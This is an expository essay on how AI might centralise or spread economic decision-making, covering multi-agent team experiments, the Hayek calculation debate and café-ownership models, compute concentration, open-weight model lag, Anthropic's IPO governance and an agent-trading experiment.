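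The benefit of adding agents also depends on how capable the model is. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested one, three, five and seven agents on command-line tasks, with some agents solving and others exploring, testing or approving. With GPT-5 mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% for one agent to 34.1% for three and 34.8% for five, then fell to 31.5% for seven, largely because the largest team often ran out of time. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the rate stayed near 10% at every team size. Larger teams used more tokens, so some of GPT-5 mini's gain may have come from the extra computation.

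Together with the 45% threshold, this suggests that a team is most useful when its members are good enough to use help but not good enough to succeed alone. If so, better models will do more of today's tasks alone, and teams will move on to harder ones. However, this pattern comes from a few tests with models that are no longer the best. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which included newer models, teams of Claude Opus 4.7 with little guidance scored within 0.001 of a single agent. The lead agent almost never delegated anything to its helpers.

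### From small teams to large ones

All these teams were tiny compared with a post-singularity society. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and left open whether much larger groups would start to specialise or be overwhelmed by messages. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents form 10 pairs and 1,024 form 523,776. A central orchestrator needs only one link to each worker, but it can become a bottleneck. *AgentCue* (2026) notes that most current systems rely on an orchestrator anyway, and that workers find it harder to organise themselves as their number grows.

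*Agensh* (2026) tried 1,024 agents with no orchestrator. The agents claimed subtasks, checked results and merged their progress through common infrastructure, so they did not have to negotiate with everyone else. On a programming task based on the document converter pandoc, the share of tests passed rose from 33.89% with one agent to 55.06% with 1,024. As the group grew, the agents developed standard workflows and specialised roles. This shows that self-organisation can work far beyond the size at which it failed for Mieczkowski and colleagues. But the return on each extra agent was small. Each of the ten doublings from one agent to 1,024 added about two percentage points on average. The extra agents might still be worth using when a deadline is short or computing is very cheap.

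A group without an orchestrator can still have a single owner, like the firm with a million agents. The scores above would be the same whoever owned the agents, so we cannot tell from them who would hold power over a society of such agents.

The agents in most of these tests also had a common goal and no reason to mislead one another. *Worse Together* (2026) studies a situation closer to a real society, looking at how performance breaks down when teams of agents serve several users at once. Evans and colleagues expect that billions of agents would need institutions like those of humans, with fixed roles that any suitable agent could fill, like "judge", "attorney" and "jury" in a courtroom.

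Some of those roles exist to create disagreement. Sander and colleagues suspect that their testing agents too readily accepted the solving agent's reading of a task, which left the final approver with little reason to object. They recommend telling such checkers to challenge the work. A court creates disagreement by giving each side its own attorney. A single judge deciding from the file alone would be quicker and cheaper, and in many cases just as accurate, but the parties would have to trust that judge completely.

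## Whether AI moves decisions to the centre

Anyone planning a whole economy would have to gather what millions of people know, and economists have argued for a century about whether that is possible. AI could move decisions to the centre by helping a planner or a head office collect such knowledge and act on it. It could also move decisions outwards by giving a shopkeeper the skills of a head office.

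### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not use its resources rationally. If the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices. Without those prices, planners could not tell which way of making something cost least. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices and use them to guide what producers made and what consumers bought.

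Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single mind ever has all the information needed to find the best use of resources. If one did, he granted, the problem would be a matter of pure logic. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is sailing half empty. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

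That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to something else. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates several claims within this argument: knowledge is local and often tacit (people can use it without being able to put it into words); conditions change too fast for a distant planner to keep up; and prices summarise what others need to know, but only where there is competition and private property. AI bears most directly on the claim about tacit knowledge. If a machine can learn what a shopkeeper knows and send it to headquarters, one reason for leaving the decision with the shopkeeper disappears, even if the other claims still hold.

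### A chain with two cafés

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Two managers, M1 and M2, each run a café, and a headquarters can work with both. The question is whether the managers or headquarters should own the cafés and their ovens. Owners have the right to decide anything that the parties' contracts do not cover.

The contracts are bound to be incomplete because nobody can write down exactly how hard a manager should try to learn her neighbourhood's tastes. She will make the effort only if she expects to keep enough of what it earns. The three parties first agree on who owns what. Each then decides how much effort to invest, and finally they produce and bargain over the proceeds. Ownership affects the bargaining because it determines what each party could earn without the others.

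Brynjolfsson and Hitzig split the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. In half of these orders, M1 joins before headquarters and can only produce alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before M2, and in the remaining third she joins last.

How ownership affects her effort depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is what her extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together, divided by what it produces when only her own café's assets are available. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that single-café output that she could produce by herself.

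Suppose an extra hour of her effort adds $60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café's assets are available. With α at 0.2, the hour would add $12 if she worked alone. If she owns the café, these two possibilities give her a sixth of $60 plus half of $12, or $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but she receives a sixth of the larger, coordinated amount. That is $15 when λ is 1.5 and $20 when λ is 2. Her share when all three parties work together is the same under either form of ownership. Headquarters, for its part, always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more in total if

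λ > 1 + 3α.

In this example the threshold is 1.6. Central ownership can also be better below it, particularly if headquarters' own investments matter much more than the managers'.

Hayek's premise changes the result. If M2 cannot pass on her knowledge, headquarters can own her ovens but cannot use them well without her, so the second café adds nothing when M1 works with headquarters alone. The coordination gain in that part of the bargaining disappears. Central ownership would take away each manager's fallback and give nothing in return, so the managers should own the cafés.

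Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge needed to run them, and the threshold applies again. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI makes knowledge transferable by turning paper records into searchable data, learning skills from examples of experienced people at work, and finding patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now infer this from its sales data.

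### From two cafés to a hundred

Transferring knowledge to headquarters does little good if headquarters cannot process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their cafés at once. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as capacity grows.

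| Cafés headquarters can process | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

A coordination gain of 12 is hard to imagine, but buying coffee in bulk and moving staff between branches might produce a gain of 1.2. By this calculation, an AI able to follow all 100 cafés at once could make central ownership worthwhile in many industries where it never was before.

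The threshold of 12 is so high partly because headquarters in the model must own either every café or none. If headquarters owned all 100 but could handle only ten, the other 90 managers would have lost their cafés for nothing. A real company with that capacity would buy about ten cafés and leave the rest alone. Chains would then grow steadily as capacity increased, with no sudden switch from local to central ownership.

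The model also assumes that each café gains the same amount from coordination whether a chain has two cafés or a hundred. If most of the savings come from the first twenty, a chain has little reason to buy the eighty-first, however much its AI can process. The gain must also differ greatly between industries. A late aircraft disrupts flights at several other airports, so airlines have more to gain from coordination than hairdressers, whose delays don't affect salons in other towns.

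Central ownership can produce more in total and still leave the managers worse off. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example with a wholesaler and a shopkeeper. To put hypothetical dollar figures on it, suppose that while only the shopkeeper understands local demand, the two bargain as equals and sell $8,000 of goods. Each receives $4,000, of which $1,000 only makes up for their effort, so each is $3,000 better off. The wholesaler then acquires an AI that predicts local demand as well as the shopkeeper can, hires her on its own terms and has her work twice as hard. Sales double to $16,000. She still receives $4,000, but all of it now only makes up for her effort, so her gain falls to zero. The wholesaler's gain, after its own effort, rises to $8,000.

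### When decisions stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would remain local. Machine learning does worst in rare situations with little data, where people may still judge better, though this advantage may shrink as AI gathers more data and learns to generalise from fewer examples. Laws can prevent mergers, restrict the pooling of personal data or require a licensed doctor to approve a treatment. People may also want a human judge or coach even if an AI would do the job better.

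Communication delay limits how far decisions can be centralised. A vehicle on Mars cannot wait many minutes for instructions from Earth whenever it meets a rock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as communication and computing improve. But thinking could become far faster, while signals cannot travel faster than light, so delay could matter more after a singularity than it does today. Delay is a reason to make decisions locally but not necessarily to own resources locally, since a Mars vehicle that steers itself still belongs to the space agency that sent it.

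In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a response to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. In many franchises, a manual already covers the local routines, while headquarters has the knowledge that is hard to write down, about marketing and supply chains. If AI can extract that knowledge, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

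In the model, this amounts to a rise in α. If AI raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold with two cafés goes from 1.6 to 3.4, so central ownership becomes much harder to justify. With 100 cafés and enough capacity for all of them, the threshold rises only from 1.2 to 1.8. Even if the managers could do everything alone, the threshold would be only about 2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar point in words. They accept that knowledge can flow outwards but expect centralisation wherever coordination matters enough. Goldfarb's argument is therefore strongest for businesses that have little to gain from being run together.

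His argument also requires many people to have access to advanced AI, which he thinks likely because computers and the internet spread widely. If only headquarters had advanced AI, α would stay low.

Both sides mention a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that one person with AI will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as centralisation, since one person would make decisions that now involve hundreds. Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralisation, because individuals could compete with large corporations. Which view is right depends on how many such companies there are. Ten thousand of them with different owners would spread decisions more widely than ten corporations of the same total value, but a single one that drove out its rivals would not.

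### Preferences that people form by choosing

A planner has to know what people want as well as what producers can make. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets in which AI agents act for people, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that some preferences are much easier to describe than others. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the style, the size and much else, and could not list every trade-off in advance. AI might work out some of these from the buyer's choices. If a buyer keeps picking houses with large windows near parks, an assistant could point out that light and green space seem to matter to them.

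This helps with preferences that people already have but haven't stated. Other preferences don't exist until people have tried things, so earlier data can't reveal them. A person may not know whether they would rather paint or run a restaurant until they have done both, and the experience may change them. In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu likewise read Hayek as concerned with how a society creates new information as well as how it processes existing information.

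A planner could let people choose and then adjust production to what they chose. Lange's planning board also worked through the prices that consumers faced. So the objection is strong against an AI that assigns everyone their goods and careers, but much weaker against an AI that owns all the factories and responds to its customers. This second AI would still decide which new products people could try, while separate companies might offer products that it had dismissed.

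If shoppers in a market all rely on one AI model, they can share its mistakes, much as they would share a planner's. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI assistants that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want. Prices still reflect people's wishes if each shopper is a tiny part of the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose a million assistants each guess what their owner would pay for a coat, and each guess is $10 too high or too low at random. The average error is about one cent. But if they all run on the same model and it guesses $2 too high, the average error is $2, and the price of coats is wrong for everyone.

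Other difficulties would remain even if a planner could predict every preference. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) notes that people who report to a planner may distort the truth to their own advantage, and that political interests may capture the planner. It adds that prices alone do not account for environmental damage or a fair distribution. A well-informed planner may also pursue the wrong goals. In Project Syndicate, Acemoglu gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

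### Who asks whom for help

Firms also have levels because some people know more than others. In the theory of knowledge hierarchies, which the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers deal with routine problems and pass hard ones up to specialists, called solvers. This saves the solvers' scarce time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to the theory.

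Each worker takes on one problem at a time and can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up. She asks for help with the rest, and each request takes a fraction *h* of the time a solver has. One solver can therefore support

*n* = 1 ÷ (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If a request takes half a unit of the solver's time, she can support five workers who each solve 60% of their problems, or ten who solve 80%. She could support 200 AI agents that solve 99%. A few very knowledgeable people might in this way supervise an enormous amount of work.

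What happens to everyone else depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as today's workers, it takes over routine work and some people move into problem-solving. The most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising AI, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people and produce less. If the AI knows as much as today's solvers, some solvers move into routine work. The least knowledgeable workers then get cheap expert help, and each remaining human solver supervises more workers. In Ide and Talamàs's analysis, AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower than with AI that can work on its own.

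In Ide and Talamàs's main model, no firm uses AI at both levels. Every copy of the AI has the same knowledge, so if one copy can't solve a problem, no other copy can. If AI did all the work in an economy, passing hard problems up would no longer be a reason for hierarchy. It could become one again if models differed, with small, cheap ones doing most tasks and passing the hardest to a large one. Ide and Talamàs find that weaker models can remain in use alongside stronger ones if they need much less computing power.

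The theory explains who solves problems but little about who owns the firms. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI at the same price and that competition eliminates profits. In their main model, they also assume that there is more work than people and AI can do together. When they drop that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. With a superintelligence, that would be everyone, and people would remain at the top of firms only as owners or because the law required it.

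### Buying or making

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy and sell each task on a market. He answered that using a market has costs, because someone must find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. A firm does a task itself when that costs less than using the market.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do these chores at very little cost. An agent can compare thousands of offers at once and negotiate with many sellers for months. The researchers expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. The efficient firm would often be smaller, and markets would coordinate the work of many firms.

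Suppose a company needs a design. Its own staff can do the work for $1,000, plus $200 of management time. An outside specialist charges $900, but finding, hiring and checking the specialist costs $400, so the company saves $100 by doing the job itself. If AI agents cut the $400 to $100, the specialist becomes $200 cheaper. But agents can also help managers. If they cut the cost of management to $50 and the cost of finding, hiring and checking the specialist only to $200, the job costs $1,050 inside the company and $1,100 outside, so it stays inside.

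Easier trade between firms would also weaken the case for central ownership in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, where λ is the gain from managing cafés together. If AI agents let independent cafés pool their orders and lend each other staff nearly as well as a chain could, λ would fall towards 1. If it reached 1, the condition for central ownership would fail, however much information headquarters could process. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that small teams of AI agents coordinated poorly when nobody assigned the tasks in advance, so λ may not fall that far soon.

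Some work would be hard to move to a market, whatever the price. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms will shrink unevenly because some investments are useful only within one relationship. A supplier that builds software around one customer's records has little use for it elsewhere, so the customer could later demand a lower price. Putting both companies under one owner removes that risk. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds the problem of responsibility. If one company's agent does the work, a second coordinates it and a third acts on the result, it may be unclear who has to defend the result if it is wrong, whereas a single firm that does all three cannot pass the blame to an outsider.

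A market full of small firms might also depend on one large one. Goldfarb mentions Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where millions of small sellers use shared tools for payments and delivery but make their own business decisions. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a platform that also supplies the agents could steer customers towards the options it prefers. Their analysis excludes superintelligence, so their forecast applies best to the years before it exists.

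### What earlier computers did

Computers moved some decisions to the centre long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose headquarters built a system in the 1980s to run its shops. The system forecast how many customers would come and told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

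Walmart did the same on a much larger scale. In 1987 it began linking its stores by satellite to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where managers could then see the sales of each product. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating each store's orders automatically, and managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock.

The four largest American retailers now make more than 40% of the sector's sales, compared with less than 15% in the 1970s. Across the American private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies that connect such trends with computing. Firms that invested more in computing grew larger, more in sales than in staff, and heavy spending on software tended to come before gains in market share. That order makes it less likely that firms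 bought software only because they were already succeeding, though good management could have caused both the spending and the gains.

Much of the decline of small shops also happened too early for computers to explain it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that small independent retailers' share of American retail sales fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite other figures, in which the share of retailers with a single shop fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. If the two series are comparable, more than half of the fall between 1948 and 2007 had happened by 1977, ten years before Walmart's satellite network.

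Walmart's effect on one small town also came before the network. In 1985, its first full year in Independence, Iowa, Walmart sold $10 million of goods there, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Other local shops must have lost nearly $8 million in sales, and a dozen businesses closed over the next four years. Finance has also played a part. Deals in which private-equity investors buy a business to add to one they already own, a common way of building chains, rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

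### What AI has done so far

Generative AI came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so it cannot have caused those older trends. Its effects are harder to see because most firms have barely started to use it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a research review, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half of those firms used it in three parts or fewer.

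The share had reached 19.8% by late April 2026, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), up from 10% in October 2025. Some of the apparent doubling comes from the Census Bureau changing its question in between, from the use of AI in producing goods and services to its use in any business function.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. The surveys in *From the firm- to the application-level* suggest that only 18% of American firms use AI, but that these firms employ about 78% of the labour force. The figures come from different surveys, but such a wide gap is hard to explain unless large employers adopt AI much more often. Size is not the only factor, since young firms also use AI more than average.

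Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found a similar pattern in OpenAI's records. American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent more on research. Companies buy and administer the product centrally, so the records leave out small firms whose staff use ordinary subscriptions. They also leave out companies that buy from OpenAI's competitors.

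It is less clear whether large firms are turning this into a lasting advantage. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises research from 2024 that linked investment in AI to higher sales and employment, with most of the growth in larger firms. Yet *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found little effect on productivity among America's biggest listed companies, even though the share using AI had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022.

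In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared American startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. In their main sample, the AI startups had 25% fewer employees, a share of managers about 15% lower and fewer levels of seniority. Investors valued them about as highly as the other startups, or roughly a third more per employee. The main sample came from Y Combinator, a selective startup programme, so its results may not be typical. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the gap in size was only 12% in a broader sample of venture-backed companies.

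AI also seems to help more people start a business. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) describes investors backing more companies with smaller sums. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that the growth in new ventures came mainly from people working alone, while the most successful ventures still mostly had teams. More people may therefore be making business decisions without the largest successes being more widely spread. A firm with few staff can still have a large market share. The firms that gained most from earlier computing increased their sales much more than their workforce.

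There is less evidence on how much freedom employees have. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) argues from existing theories that AI will gather data and decisions at the centre of a company and leave many workers following its recommendations. Chatterji and colleagues found that in companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career staff sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. By this count, the people at the top are not the main users of AI. But a junior employee might send the same number of messages whether she uses AI to settle questions that once went to her boss or carries out its instructions, as the managers at Mrs. Fields did.

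## Who can obtain advanced AI, and what unequal access does

AI can free a restaurant owner from her chain's head office only if she can get AI good enough to do the head office's work. Basic access is already widespread. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the number of people using OpenAI's products at around one billion. But a few companies train the strongest models and decide who may use them and at what price. Everyone else can rent those models or run free ones that are some months behind.

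### Why a few companies supply the best models

A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $100 a year. With 100 million customers, the company can cover its costs in the first year by charging each of them $200. A rival with 10 million customers would have to charge $1,100 for an identical model.

Our World in Data reports that the amount of computing behind notable models has multiplied by about 4.3 every year since 2010, and that the seven largest known training runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no computation estimate, so other runs may belong among the largest. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, but the leading developers mostly use the savings to build more capable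 models.

Revenue from one model helps to pay for the next. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That is close to $40 billion a year, or up to 60% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts at more than $65 billion in August. Some of this computing serves customers, and the rest is used for research and training. At OpenAI in 2025, the split was about even.

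Chinese developers have much less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Such comparisons are rough because companies count sales differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, when a cloud provider sold $100 of access to a model, Anthropic recorded all $100 as revenue, while OpenAI, until 2026, recorded $20.

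Chips and electricity are scarce as well as expensive. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes that demand still exceeds supply. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. When supply is this tight, companies that can sign large contracts years ahead get most of it.

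Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how quickly computing power could become concentrated. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 36% after two years and about 84% after five. Soon after that, they could grow only as fast as the industry made chips. Continuing to quadruple would then require annual spending on chips and data centres, already near $1 trillion, to more than double every year. Concentration would therefore slow the leaders' growth, unless AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

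### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the five best-equipped developers were using in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

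| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, against a world total of 16 to 20 million, depending on how many recently sold chips were already running. More than half of the world's AI compute was therefore used for other things, such as choosing what people see on social media, running open-weight models or serving smaller developers. A newcomer with enough money could in principle rent some of it. Even direct competitors rent to each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

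A developer that rents chips still depends on the cloud company that owns them, which can raise its prices when a contract ends or keep scarce chips for its own models. The industry therefore looks more open when measured by who uses the chips than by who owns them.

The gap between countries is wider still. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at only a little over 5%, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that they rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, around a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's own chips have not closed the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than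 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### How advanced AI spreads

A developer that is behind the leader can save much of the cost of research through distillation, which means putting a large number of questions to the leader's model and training its own model on the answers. This works only on models that the leader has released, and the leader can close the accounts of users who ask suspiciously many questions.

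Developers can also train one model across several sites. Chips normally exchange results after every training step, so they must be close together and linked by very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps and then combine what they have learned. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The following year, the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. Based on the model's size and its trillion training tokens, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, some 16,000 times fewer than the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many small owners could pool their chips this way, but they would need an enormous number of chips to train a leading model.

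Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, do more to spread access than either method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

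Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The British government's AI institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests deliberately, or the questions can end up in their training data, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on new tasks. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

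If progress speeds up, the gap in what models can do can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If capability doubled every month, a model 93 days behind would be about an eighth as capable as the leading model.

A user who has a model's parameters also needs the hardware to run it. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 14 of them. Smaller models fit on home computers, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best of these matched the most advanced models from a year or less earlier. Most people who want to use a large open model pay a hosting company to run it. Any host can offer the same model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. In July 2026, the typical leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest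 was about 90% cheaper.

Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. They write that this worries investors, because if open models are good enough for most work at a fraction of the price, the leaders cannot charge much more than their running costs and will lose the revenue that pays for new models. That would badly hurt a leader with long contracts, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic's revenue shows, though, that customers have so far paid for the extra months of progress. They will probably keep doing so for work in which a small difference in quality is worth a lot, such as finding a drug before a competitor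 does.

### Why free information can favour the rich

Open models may spread the ability to use AI without spreading the profits. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero and its producers cannot recover their costs. The profits go to those who can use the information on a large scale.

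Suppose a small laboratory spends $1 million to discover a better battery design and publishes it. Anyone's AI can read the paper and work out how to make the battery, but only a company with $5 billion for a factory can produce it. Better AI makes this worse for the laboratory by removing the need for the skill and time that copying used to take. At the extreme, Vincent and colleagues describe a "capital singularity", in which money, information and market power end up with very few actors or even one. They doubt that open models would prevent it if the best closed models stay ahead, or if making money from open ones takes capital.

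One proposal is for writers, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over the use of their work. This could give those producers an income, but it could also raise the cost of entering the AI industry. A company with $65 billion in revenue can afford to license every newspaper, while a new developer may not be able to.

The argument also applies to AI developers, since a model's answers are information that others can copy. Distillation and open weights limit what a developer can earn from a model, just as free copies limit what a journalist can earn from an article. Easy copying therefore weakens anyone whose only asset is information and favours the owners of things that are hard to copy, which in the AI industry are mainly chips, power stations and long-standing customer relationships.

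### Many shareholders, few decision-makers

People can also gain from AI by owning shares in the companies that make it. Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale alongside it. But its filing the month before set up five classes of common stock, and only one of them was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

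Each Anthropic share on public sale carries one vote. A company called Founder LLC owns a single share of another class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Founder LLC can therefore pass a proposal on those matters even if every other shareholder votes against it. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, identifies Founder LLC's members as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the group leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder.

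A separate trust, rather than the founders' share, elects a majority of the board, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains, and a board can normally replace the chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and as giving the trust control once enough founders have left. Power at the top is therefore somewhat divided, but only between two small groups, and public investors control neither. This arrangement could protect long-term research from shareholders who want quick profits, as Popular AI notes, but it would equally protect a bad decision about who may use Claude.

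Millions of people could hold Anthropic stock through their pensions and grow richer as the company succeeds, but still have no say in how it uses its models. Income from AI would be fairly widely spread but decision rights would not, much as in the example of the citizens' fund that owned a million agents.

Some of the new shareholders have more influence than their votes alone give them. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google, which supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it through its Gemini models, bought about $10 billion. These ties make the industry less divided than a list of five leading developers suggests.

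### An economy of unequal agents

Suppose everyone has an AI agent to buy, sell and negotiate for them, but some agents are better than others. A seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30, so a deal creates $20 of value for them to share. Two equal agents might settle on a price of $20, which leaves each person $10 better off. If the seller's agent is stronger and gets $26, the seller gains $16 and the buyer gains $4. Both still benefit, and their combined gain is still $20. A better agent may also create value by finding a buyer whom a weaker one would have missed. Experiments can measure whether unequal agents mostly shift value between people or mostly create more of it.

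In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents traded on behalf of its staff. For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then haggled over real possessions on the office messaging system, and no human could intervene. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

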